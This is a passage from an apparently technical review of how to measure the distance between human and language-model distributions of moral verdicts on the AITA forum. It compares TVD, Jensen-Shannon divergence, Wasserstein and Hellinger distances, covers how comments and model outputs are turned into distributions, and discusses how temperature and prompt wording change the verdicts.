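| Square root of JSD in bits | 0.393 | 1 | 0.558 |
| Square root of JSD in nats | 0.327 | 0.833 | 0.465 |
| Sum of the two KL divergences in nats | 0.214 | 1.386 | 0.432 |

The fourth row is the least obvious choice, but it is what researchers get by default from SciPy, a widely used Python library of scientific functions. According to SciPy's documentation, the function `jensenshannon` returns the square root of the divergence. If the user doesn't specify a base, it uses the default of SciPy's entropy function, which is the natural logarithm. In one of the documentation's examples, the result for the distributions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.4645, the value in the table's last column. Setting the base to 2 and squaring the result gives JSD in bits.

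SciPy's function also rescales its inputs to sum to one, so it accepts raw counts of verdicts. This rescaling can hide a mistake. By default, the function compares tables column by column. If each row is a dilemma and each column a verdict, it rescales the NTA column across all the dilemmas and compares the human column with the model's. The output then has one number per verdict instead of one per dilemma. Setting `axis=1` compares the tables row by row.

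Three other packages have functions that return the divergence itself, but with different defaults. The function on R Documentation's *jsd* page uses natural logarithms by default and returns individual values unless the user asks for the total, which would be 0.107 for the running example. dit's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* page, for another Python library, describes a function that uses equal weights unless the user supplies others. The function on Lightning AI's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* page averages over all the pairs of distributions it receives, so the figures for individual dilemmas are lost unless the user turns the averaging off.

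A "JSD of 0.3" reported without further detail is therefore hard to interpret. It could be 0.3 bits, or 0.3 nats, which is 0.43 bits. If it is a square root, the divergence is 0.09 bits with base-2 logarithms and 0.13 bits with natural logarithms. Stating the maximum possible value doesn't fully resolve this, because the divergence in bits and its square root both range from 0 to 1.

For two papers' figures to be comparable, each paper has to state:

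- whether the figure is the divergence or its square root;
- the base of the logarithm;
- the weights on the two distributions, if they are not equal;
- the list of verdicts, including any that the researchers merged or dropped;
- whether they computed the figure for each dilemma and then averaged, and if so whether they averaged divergences or square roots;
- how many human judgements and how many model answers each distribution rests on, because small samples push JSD upwards.

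## When the two measures disagree

TVD and JSD always agree at 0 and 1, the ends of the scale. In between, one model can be closer to a community by TVD while another is closer by JSD. JSD values below are in bits unless otherwise noted.

### How far apart the two numbers can be

The TVD between two distributions limits what their JSD can be:

$$1 - h\!\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{TVD}}{2}\right) \;\le\; \mathrm{JSD} \;\le\; \mathrm{TVD}.$$

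Here $h(x)$ is the entropy of a two-way split with shares $x$ and $1-x$. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (Sason, 2015) proves the lower limit, and *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021) gives the upper one. Their formulas look different from this one because both papers use nats, Sason uses twice the JSD, and Corander and colleagues omit the ½ from TVD.

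| TVD | Lowest possible JSD | Highest JSD with two verdicts | Highest JSD with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.052 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.108 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.531 | 0.610 | 0.80 |

Briët and Harremoës (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, derived the tighter upper limit for two verdicts, which is reached when one side is unanimous. Harremoës and Vajda (2010), in *Joint Range of f-divergences*, report that three categories can produce every combination of TVD and JSD that more categories can. So the two measures can disagree less in a study that keeps only NTA and YTA than in one that keeps all five verdicts.

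At a TVD of 0.20, JSD can be anywhere from 0.029 to 0.200. It is lowest when the two distributions are mirror images. For example, the community might give NTA 60% of the time and YTA 40%, while the model gives NTA 40% and YTA 60%. Each verdict then only weakly indicates its source, since an NTA came from the community with probability 0.6 and a YTA came from the model with probability 0.6.

For the highest value, suppose that both sides give NTA 80% of the time, but the community's other judgements are all ESH and the model's are all NAH. An NTA is equally likely to come from either side, but an ESH must come from the community and a NAH from the model. Someone who guesses the source from one verdict is right 60% of the time in both examples, so the TVD is the same. The average information about the source is about seven times greater in the second example, because certainty about a fifth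 of the verdicts provides more bits than a slight lean on all of them.

### Where the difference comes from

For each verdict, divide the difference between the two shares by their sum. The result is the relative gap, $r_k = |p_k - q_k|/(p_k + q_k)$. It is 0 when both sides give the verdict equally often and 1 when only one side gives it. Both measures are averages over the verdicts, weighted by the midpoint $m$:

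$$\mathrm{TVD} = \sum_k m_k\, r_k, \qquad \mathrm{JSD} = \sum_k m_k\, g(r_k), \qquad g(r) = 1 - h\!\left(\frac{1-r}{2}\right).$$

The two measures differ only in that Jensen-Shannon divergence applies the function $g$ to each relative gap. This function shrinks every relative gap except 0 and 1. For instance, it reduces a relative gap of 0.24 to 0.04 and one of 0.43 to 0.14.

| Verdict | Midpoint $m$ | Relative gap | Contribution to TVD | Contribution to JSD |
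|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | 0.725 | 0.24 | 0.175 (50%) | 0.031 (20%) |
| YTA | 0.175 | 0.43 | 0.075 (21%) | 0.024 (15%) |
| ESH, NAH and INFO | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 (29%) | 0.10 (65%) |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.35 | 0.155 |

The three verdicts that the model never gave contribute 0.10 to each measure, which is 29% of the TVD but 65% of the JSD. The model's excess of NTA answers makes up half of the TVD but only a fifth of the JSD.

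The two limits follow from the shape of $g$. Since $g(r)$ is never greater than $r$, JSD is never greater than TVD, and the two are equal only if every relative gap is 0 or 1. The average of $r_k$ is TVD and $g$ curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality JSD, the average of $g(r_k)$, is at least $g(\mathrm{TVD})$. JSD reaches this lower limit when every verdict has the same relative gap. The same reasoning applies to averages over many dilemmas, so a study's mean JSD must lie within the limits set by its mean TVD.

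### A reversal

Suppose that 60% of a community says NTA and 40% says YTA, and compare two models with it.

| | NTA | YTA | ESH | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | | |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.046 |

A is closer by TVD, but B is much closer by JSD because A gives ESH, a verdict that nobody in the community gave. This verdict alone adds 0.10 to A's JSD.

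The JSD ranking would be hard to defend here. Model B usually sides against the poster on a dilemma where most of the community sides with the poster. Model A faults the poster in 40% of its answers, the same share as the community, and differs only in how often it also faults the other party. If a researcher merged YTA with ESH, A would match the community perfectly and B's distances would not change.

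JSD can give the more sensible ranking too. If a community says NTA 90% of the time and YTA 10%, a model that always answers NTA has a TVD of 0.10 and a JSD of 0.052. A second model that answers NTA 78% of the time and YTA 22% has a TVD of 0.12 and a JSD of 0.020. The first model is slightly closer by TVD, although it leaves out the minority's view completely. It depends on the study's purpose whether leaving out the minority should count for more than somewhat overstating its size.

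The two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders, but such reversals need not be common. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* reports both measures for four models, and the models rank in the same order on both, apart from ties.

| Compared with humans | TVD, fine-grained labels | JSD, fine-grained labels | TVD, high-level labels | JSD, high-level labels |
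|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

When TVD is 0.57, JSD can be as low as 0.25, so values of 0.47 and 0.48 are fairly high in the possible range. This suggests that much of the distance comes from labels that one side used and the other rarely or never did.

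The limits can also show which version of JSD a paper reports. The formula in the study of parliamentary debates doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. Its randomized baseline has a TVD of 0.75 and a JSD of 0.69, but at that TVD a divergence in nats could be at most 0.52. The figures cannot be square roots either. For two groups of humans and the high-level labels, the TVD is 0.19 and the JSD is 0.12, but the square root would have to be at least 0.13 in nats or 0.16 in bits. The figures must therefore be divergences in bits.

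### Small gaps and large ones

When both sides give every verdict and the gap is small, TVD grows in proportion to the gap and JSD grows with its square. For a community that splits evenly between two verdicts, the figures are:

| Model's split | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 0.05 | 0.0018 |
| 60–40 | 0.10 | 0.0073 |
| 70–30 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| 90–10 | 0.40 | 0.147 |

Each doubling of the TVD multiplies the JSD by four or a little more. Corander and colleagues prove a general version of this. Converted to bits, their result puts the JSD between $0.72\,\mathrm{TVD}^2$ and $1.44\,\mathrm{TVD}^2/s$, where $s$ is the smallest share that either side gives to any verdict. The upper limit becomes useless as $s$ approaches zero, because a verdict that only one side gives adds half its share to the JSD, so its contribution grows in proportion to the share, not its square.

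When a study averages over dilemmas, squaring can let a few badly missed dilemmas dominate the mean JSD. Suppose a community splits evenly on each of ten dilemmas. Model C splits 60–40 on all ten. Model D splits evenly on nine and gives the same verdict every time on the tenth. D's mean TVD is half of C's (0.05 versus 0.10), but its mean JSD is more than four times as high (0.031 versus 0.007).

Someone who wants to know how many answers would have to change should use the mean TVD, and someone who worries about occasional large failures may prefer the mean JSD. But the second person would learn more from the full list of distances, or from the worst tenth of them, than from either mean. The mean Jensen-Shannon distance, which gives large gaps less weight than JSD does, is 0.085 for C and 0.056 for D, so it ranks them in the same order as the mean TVD.

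### Direction

Like TVD, JSD does not show whether a model is more lenient or harsher than the people it is compared with. If 70% of a community finds an action acceptable, a model at 90% has a JSD of 0.047 and a model at 50% has a JSD of 0.030. The first figure is higher because the gap between 70% and 90% is nearer the end of the scale, not because the model is more lenient. If 30% of the community found the action acceptable, the harsher model, at 10%, would have a higher JSD than the more lenient one, at 50%.

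For AITA verdicts, one can recover the direction of the gap by taking the share of the model's answers that fault the poster (YTA or ESH) and subtracting the same share for the community. In the running example, the difference is 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25, so the model faults the poster less often than people do.

A second signed difference, the model's entropy minus the human entropy, shows whether the model is more or less divided than the community. In the running example it is 0.469 − 1.711 = −1.242 bits, so the model is far less divided. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) uses this difference alongside TVD, but takes its absolute value before averaging over questions, which discards the sign. Reporting the plain average as well would keep it.

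For numerical answers, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of how well models simulate human business decisions, splits the gap into mismatches in the mean and the spread. This shows whether a change to the model shifted its typical answer or made its answers more varied. The same split would work for moral questions with numerical ratings, but not for verdicts such as NTA and ESH, which can't be averaged.

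### Order, and the Wasserstein distance

TVD and JSD also ignore any order among the possible answers. This is appropriate for the five AITA verdicts, but some studies use ratings. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models answer moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. Suppose everyone in a community chose 4, one model always chose 5, and another always chose 7. Both models would have a TVD of 1 and a JSD of 1, even though the first is much closer to the community.

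The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where moving a share of the answers by one step costs that share and moving it by three steps costs three times as much. For answers in order from 1 to $K$, it is

$$W(p,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} |P_i - Q_i|,$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of answers at or below $i$. The two models above are 1 step and 3 steps from the community. If every move between different answers cost the same, the least total cost would simply be the TVD, so *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes TVD as the natural counterpart of the Wasserstein distance for unordered answers. With only two answers, the Wasserstein distance and TVD are identical.

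Several papers choose a measure based on the type of question. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and TVD for unordered ones. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers, but uses the Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered ones. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition to predict how human annotators disagree. Its organizers used the Wasserstein distance for ratings and the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the TVD, for other labels.

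The weakness of the Wasserstein distance is that someone has to decide how far apart the answers are. Counting the positions between answers on the scale makes every step equal, but the step from "acceptable" to "slightly wrong" may matter more to people than the step from "very wrong" to "extremely wrong". *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own Wasserstein figures and reports the Jensen-Shannon distance next to them.

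A researcher could still define distances between the AITA verdicts. NTA, YTA, ESH and NAH each specify whether the poster is at fault and whether the other party is, so one option is to count the parties whose blame changes. The distance from NTA to ESH or NAH would then be 1, and the distance from NTA to YTA would be 2. In the reversal example, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.20 for model A and 0.50 for model B, so A would be far closer. However, these distances are a moral assumption, and INFO has no obvious place among them.

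### Three measures on the same survey questions

Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared language models with public opinion in 12 Asian countries and territories, using surveys by the Pew Research Center. They reported JSD, a score based on the Wasserstein distance, and the Hellinger distance, which is

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k q_k}}.$$

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.372 for the running example. The JSD is always between 1 and 1.44 times the square of the Hellinger distance, so the two usually rank models the same way. In the reversal example, the Hellinger distance is 0.34 for A and 0.18 for B, which is the same order as JSD gives.

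Their Wasserstein score divides the distance by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from 1, so higher is better. Questions about religion gave these results:

| Model | Wasserstein score, other questions | Wasserstein score, religion | Change in JSD | Change in Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 95.2% | 90.2% | −0.004 | +0.008 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 94.6% | 89.9% | −0.018 | −0.019 |

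Both models represent people's views on religion less well than their views on other subjects by the Wasserstein score, but about as well or slightly better by JSD. One possible explanation is that the models' errors on religion put answers further along the scale from where people put them, a distance which JSD does not measure. Another is that the religion questions have fewer options. If a fifth of the answers are one step off, the Wasserstein score falls by 20 points on a question with two options and by less than 7 points on a question with four, although the TVD is 0.20 in both cases. Separating the two explanations would require comparing questions with the same number of options.

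Dividing by the largest possible distance also makes high scores easy to misread. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses the same score and reports an average of 0.86 for GPT-5 across 66 countries and regions. This does not mean that 86% of the answers match. If everyone in a population gave the same answer to a ten-point question and a model always answered one step away, the model would score 0.89, even though none of its answers would match and the TVD would be 1.

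Shankar and colleagues also report that prompting in a local language reduces JSD while barely changing the Hellinger distance. For Gemma-3 in Sri Lanka, JSD falls from 0.47 to 0.32 and the Hellinger distance from 0.49 to 0.47. The JSD figures need checking, because the paper calls them divergences in some places and distances in others, and neither interpretation fits all of them if the JSD and Hellinger averages cover the same questions. A Jensen-Shannon distance in bits cannot be smaller than the Hellinger distance, but for Llama-3.2 in Taiwan with Chinese prompts, JSD is 0.81 and the Hellinger distance is 0.86. An average divergence in bits cannot exceed the average Hellinger distance by more than about 3%, but for Mistral-7B in Korea with English prompts, JSD is 0.53 and the Hellinger distance is 0.48. Natural logarithms would not explain the figures either, because one JSD figure is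 0.88 and the largest possible value would be 0.83.

### Choosing a measure

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) objects that the choice among these measures can be arbitrary. The choice is less arbitrary if the researcher bases it on the research question, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) also advises.

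| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| What share of the model's answers would have to change to match the community? | TVD |
| How much does one verdict reveal about whether it came from the model or the community? | JSD |
| Does the model leave out verdicts that people give? | JSD, with a list of the missing verdicts |
| How do several models and communities group together? | TVD or Jensen-Shannon distance |
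| Is the model harsher or more lenient? | Signed difference in the share that faults the poster |
| Is the model more or less divided than people are? | Signed difference in entropy |
| How far apart are ratings on an ordered scale? | Wasserstein distance |

For a single summary figure on AITA verdicts, TVD is probably the better choice, because readers can interpret it without knowing information theory. Reporting JSD as well takes little extra work and helps show what kind of difference produces the gap. If the JSD is close to the TVD, most of the gap comes from verdicts that one side gives and the other almost never does. If the JSD is close to the lowest value possible for that TVD, the two sides give the same verdicts in different proportions.

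## Turning comments and model answers into two distributions

In the running example, both distributions were given. In practice, a researcher has to build the human distribution, $p$, from forum comments and the model distribution, $q$, from a model's output. Some of the choices made in building them can change the distance more than switching models does.

### Counting comments

Chen and colleagues take verdicts from top-level comments on AITA, which respond directly to the post and usually contain one of the labels. A label in a reply to another comment may only repeat or dispute someone else's verdict.

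A program searches each top-level comment for a label, and $p$ is the share of labelled comments with each verdict. A comment such as "I was leaning YTA, but NTA" contains two labels, so the program needs a rule for choosing between them. Taking the first would record the opposite of what the commenter decided. Someone who comments twice should count once. The program drops comments with no label unless a person or a model reads them and assigns one.

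### The official verdict and upvotes

The official verdict on a post comes from a single comment, as *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) describes. Each upvote from a reader adds 1 to a comment's score, and each downvote subtracts 1. After 18 hours, a bot displays the top-scoring comment's label on the post.

The official verdict can therefore differ from the most common one. If 60 commenters say YTA and 40 say NTA, but the comment with the most upvotes is one of the 40, the official verdict is NTA. Two studies of the same posts may report different community verdicts if one scores models against official verdicts and the other counts comments.

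Researchers could also use the scores as weights, so that a comment with 500 points counts 500 times as much as a comment with one. If comment $i$ has score $s_i$ and verdict $v_i$, the weighted share of verdict $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i = k} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

The effect can be large. Suppose that the 100 comments in the running example have 1,000 points between them, and that the points are more lopsided than the comments:

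| Verdict | Share of comments | Share of points | Model $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| YTA | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| ESH | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| NAH | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0 |
| INFO | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0 |

The model's TVD from the comments is 0.35, but its TVD from the points is only 0.04.

Weighting comments by score includes the many readers who vote without commenting. But readers may upvote a comment for a joke or a well-made argument rather than its verdict, and early comments have longer to collect votes. Negative scores also can't be used as shares, and setting them to zero would erase the verdicts that readers disliked most, which are often the minority views that a distribution is supposed to preserve. Counting each commenter once is probably the better default for measuring disagreement.

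### Who comments, and how sure they are

The people who comment on AITA are not a random sample of the public, and their verdicts depend partly on who they are. Herd (2026) reports on a University of Maryland analysis of 126,000 comments on 36,163 posts. Commenters were more likely to answer NTA, and expressed more empathy, when they shared the poster's gender or were close to the poster's age. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole* (2026) gives the sizes of these effects:

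- Commenters of the poster's gender were 3.18 percentage points more likely to answer NTA.
- If they shared the poster's gender but not the other party's, the difference was 5.4 points.
- Each time the ratio between the two ages narrowed by a factor of 1.5, NTA became 1.03 points more likely. For a 20-year-old poster, that is the difference between a commenter aged 45 and one aged 30.

These are correlations, and they come from the minority of commenters whose age and gender the researchers could establish. If they hold for commenters in general, a thread where everyone shares the poster's gender would have an NTA share about 3 percentage points higher than a thread where nobody does, so the TVD between the two human distributions would be at least 0.03. That is small compared with a TVD of 0.35, but ten times the gap between the two best models in the survey comparison by Meister and colleagues.

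The sample also skews young. The researchers compared ages 20, 26 and 38 because of the ages in their data. Age mattered less to the verdicts of older commenters, so a forum with older commenters might produce a somewhat different $p$ for the same posts.

MoralMoments, the dataset that Chen and colleagues built for their experiment, shows how divided and how certain commenters are. It has 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas, with an average of about 406 per dilemma and a minimum of 50. The size of the minority varies widely between dilemmas. The dataset can't be used to estimate how divided AITA is on average, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included extra posts with close splits.

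A language model classified each comment as certain or uncertain, and each side's certainty is the share of its comments classified as certain. The majority is usually more certain when the minority is smaller than about 30%, but near an even split either side can be more certain.

The human distribution ignores this difference in certainty, because "NTA, obviously" and "NTA, I guess" each count once. Suppose 75% of commenters say NTA and 80% of them are certain, while 25% say YTA and 60% of them are certain. Counting only the certain comments would change the split from 75–25 to 80–20. On lopsided posts, the raw shares probably understate how strongly the community leans.

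Commenters may also influence each other. In the experiment, after participants saw how the forum had split, their confidence rose in 25.9% of the judgements where it had room to rise, against 8.6% in the control group. Commenters who read earlier replies before writing their own see similar information, so their verdicts are probably not independent.

### Four ways to obtain the model distribution

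| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The same prompt, many times | A count of each verdict |
| Token probabilities | One prompt, with access to the model's probabilities | A probability for each verdict |
| Stated percentages | One prompt that asks how a group of people would answer | The model's estimate of the group's shares |
| Mixing | Prompts for many personas, or one prompt for several models | An average of several distributions |

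### Repeated sampling and temperature

Repeated sampling is closest to what users experience, since each user who asks about a dilemma gets one draw from $q$. Its main weakness is that models repeat their verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the same AITA prompt three times, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the posts and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%.

How much a model repeats itself depends on the temperature. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature, $T$, rescales these probabilities before the draw. If the verdict is a single token at the start of the answer, and $q_k$ is its probability at a temperature of 1, the rescaled probability is

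$$q_k(T) = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose that the model in the running example gave its 90–10 split at a temperature of 1.

| Temperature | NTA | YTA | TVD from the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Two studies of the same model can report very different distances if one samples at a temperature of 0.4, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did, and the other at 1. If the model writes its reasons first, the formula no longer applies directly to the verdict, because the temperature also changes the reasons.

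Raising the temperature does not reliably fix repetition. It makes unlikely verdicts more common, but a verdict with almost no probability stays rare unless the temperature is so high that the text becomes incoherent. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives an example from air travel. It compares the destinations that Llama-3.3-70B generated one at a time with the shares it generated when prompted for a whole distribution. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and still 0.61 at 1.0. In 300 calls the model generated only two different destinations, while a single whole-distribution response covered 35.

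### Token probabilities

A researcher can read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. They send the prompt once, find the probability of each verdict label as the next token, and rescale these probabilities to sum to one.

"NTA", "nta" and "NTA" after a space may all be different tokens for the same label. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer. Suppose a model gives "NTA" a probability of 0.60, "NTA" after a space 0.12 and "YTA" 0.08. The remaining 0.20 goes to words such as "I" or "This". The labels total 0.80, so the rescaled distribution is $0.72/0.80 = 0.90$ for NTA and $0.08/0.80 = 0.10$ for YTA. Rescaling leaves out the other 0.20, some of which may have been the start of a refusal.

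The method has practical limits. Many companies reveal probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so a rare verdict may be missing from the list. If a model splits its labels into several tokens, NTA and NAH may both begin with "N", and the first token can't separate them. The probabilities are also hard to interpret when the model explains itself before answering, because the explanation has usually determined the verdict, and a different explanation could have led to a different one.

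When the verdict comes first, sampling at a temperature of 1 would eventually give the same distribution as the token probabilities. Using token probabilities therefore removes the sampling noise but not the repetition. For GPT-4, Meister and colleagues found a mean TVD of 0.550 between the token probabilities and the survey answers of the group it was meant to imitate, far worse than the 0.363 for the even spread. Choosing a better temperature for the probabilities lowered GPT-4's mean TVD to 0.273, but lowered Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469.

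A simpler test suggests that ignorance of people's opinions is not the only cause. Meister and colleagues asked models to simulate a biased coin and gave the chance of heads in the prompt. The token probabilities for heads and tails were still far from that chance, but the results were much closer when the models stated the chance or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips.

### Stated percentages

The third method asks the model for the distribution itself, with a prompt such as "What percentage of commenters would give each verdict?" The model returns five numbers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asks three times, averages the answers, rescales any that don't sum to one and discards invalid ones.

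Meister and colleagues compared stated percentages with token probabilities and with a sequence of 30 answers that the model writes in one response, as if 30 members of the group were answering in turn. These are the mean TVDs over their three datasets:

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
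| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The choice of method matters more here than the choice of model. GPT-4 does better than GPT-3.5-Turbo when the model's distribution comes from stated percentages, but worse when it comes from token probabilities.

Crowd workers tried the same task on two of the datasets, one about political and social opinions and one about which books people would read. Their mean TVD was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 when it stated percentages and 0.237 when it wrote a sequence of answers. Doing better than the crowd workers is a modest achievement, since people are known to misjudge the views of political opponents. Part of GPT-4's higher TVD on sequences comes from their length, because 30 random draws from the true distribution would have a mean TVD of 0.115 from it across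 all three datasets.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer studies mostly find the same contrast. In *SimBench* (2025), stated percentages did better than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model tested, meaning those with extra training to follow instructions. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were closer to people when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled them repeatedly, but models built to predict human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests with 200 calls per condition, mainly to GPT-4o, and a replication on newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

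The most relevant new evidence comes from *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 727 Americans rated 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The researchers then tried several ways to recover the spread of ratings from four models. One was to ask for a rating 500 times at a temperature of 1. Others asked for the share of people who would choose each rating, the mean and standard deviation of the ratings, or a more detailed description of the distribution's shape. Another averaged the stated shares with a curve built from the mean and standard deviation.

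Asking about the distribution generally beat the 500 repeated ratings on TVD, Jensen-Shannon distance and Wasserstein distance, but the best version depended on the model. GPT-5 did best with stated shares, alone or in the averaged method. GPT-3.5 did poorly with stated shares and best with a mean and standard deviation. Qwen-3-32B returned usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and even those were less accurate than its other estimates of the distribution. (A mean and standard deviation need a numerical scale, so for AITA verdicts only the shares would work.)

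The models' estimates of disagreement were informative but far from exact. Across scenarios, the standard deviation a model predicted correlated with the real one at 0.32 for GPT-3.5, 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.53 for GPT-5.

The repeated prompt in this comparison asked for the model's own rating of each scenario, while the other prompts asked about people's ratings, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning people rather than from the change of method. Dillion and colleagues ran a second test with survey questions about family values from 32 countries. It is fairer because the repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. Repeated sampling was still the least accurate method for both GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B.

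Stated percentages, however, measure something different from a model's own verdicts. A model could predict the community's shares perfectly and still give every user a verdict of "not at fault". Researchers need to sample a chatbot's advice to find out whether it reflects a community's disagreement. Stated percentages are the right choice for testing whether the chatbot could report that disagreement to users. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) studies the gap between stated percentages and token probabilities, and measures how often the two differ on the most likely answer.

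### Mixing personas or models

Another way to get more variety is to have the model answer in the role of many different people and pool the results. Each persona is a short description of a person, with details such as age, country, education and religion. For the family-values questions, Dillion and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the details of 500 real participants from each country. The pooled answers were closer to the human distributions than repeated sampling was, but not as close as the best direct estimates. For individual participants, the correlation between the model's answers and the real ones was only 0.28.

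Asking a model to answer as different personas can make its answers less repetitive but more stereotyped. When Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as Democrats, the simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats, and "very likely" to read it 25% of the time, compared with 12%. Showing the models the real distributions for five similar questions reduced the gap considerably. Personas are also harder to create for AITA because most commenters don't disclose the details a persona would need.

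Averaging over several models also adds variety, because verdicts vary more between models than between repeated runs of one model. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, two models gave the same verdict on an AITA post 70.8% of the time on average. The combined distribution's TVD from the community can't exceed the average TVD of the individual models, and it is often smaller, as it was in the study of German parliamentary debates.

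This improvement can be misleading. If a community splits evenly between NTA and YTA, a model that always answers NTA has a TVD of 0.50, and so does a model that always answers YTA. The average of their answers has a TVD of 0, yet a user of either model would never see the verdict that the other half of the community holds.

### How the prompt changes the verdicts

All four methods depend on the prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on 100 AITA posts with three alternatives to their standard prompt, which asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first. Another moved the standard instructions to the system prompt, a separate block of text that developers use to instruct a model. The last gave the model only the post, and a second model converted the free-text reply into a verdict. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

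| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Explanation first | System prompt | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21.0% | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13.0% | 11.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27.0% | 19.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 30.0% | 21.0% | 69.0% |
| All | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary AITA posts. The sample had equal numbers of posts that GPT-4.1 judged NTA, YTA, ESH and NAH, whereas NTA verdicts are the most common on the forum and the most stable. Some of the changes under free text are probably also conversion errors. Two people who converted 100 replies, including many difficult ones, agreed on 66.1% of them when using five labels and on 88.7% when deciding only whether the reply blamed the poster.

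Still, the free-text prompt also changed the overall distribution of verdicts. The share of YTA fell from 38.2% with the standard prompt to 9.2%, so the TVD between the two sets of answers is at least 0.29. Researchers who use the standard prompt and researchers who study ordinary chatbot conversations could reach different conclusions about whether the same model is too lenient.

The wording of the dilemma also affects the verdict. Retelling a post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, while small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5%, about as many as chance would. Shaw and colleagues put short, unpleasant, unrelated stories, such as a description of a foul smell, before 250 AITA posts. This raised the share of ESH verdicts from Gemma-3-4B by 7.1% but had no significant effect on GPT-4.1.

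### Yes-or-no questions and label order

Studies with two verdicts often ask a yes-or-no question, which brings its own biases. A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?" Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models in 23 configurations on classic moral dilemmas, with 1.35 million trials in total. By varying the question, the order of the answers and their labels independently, Huang separated three biases:

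- a pull toward the word "yes" or the word "no";
- a pull toward whichever answer comes first or last;
- a pull toward affirming or rejecting the proposal, whatever the labels.

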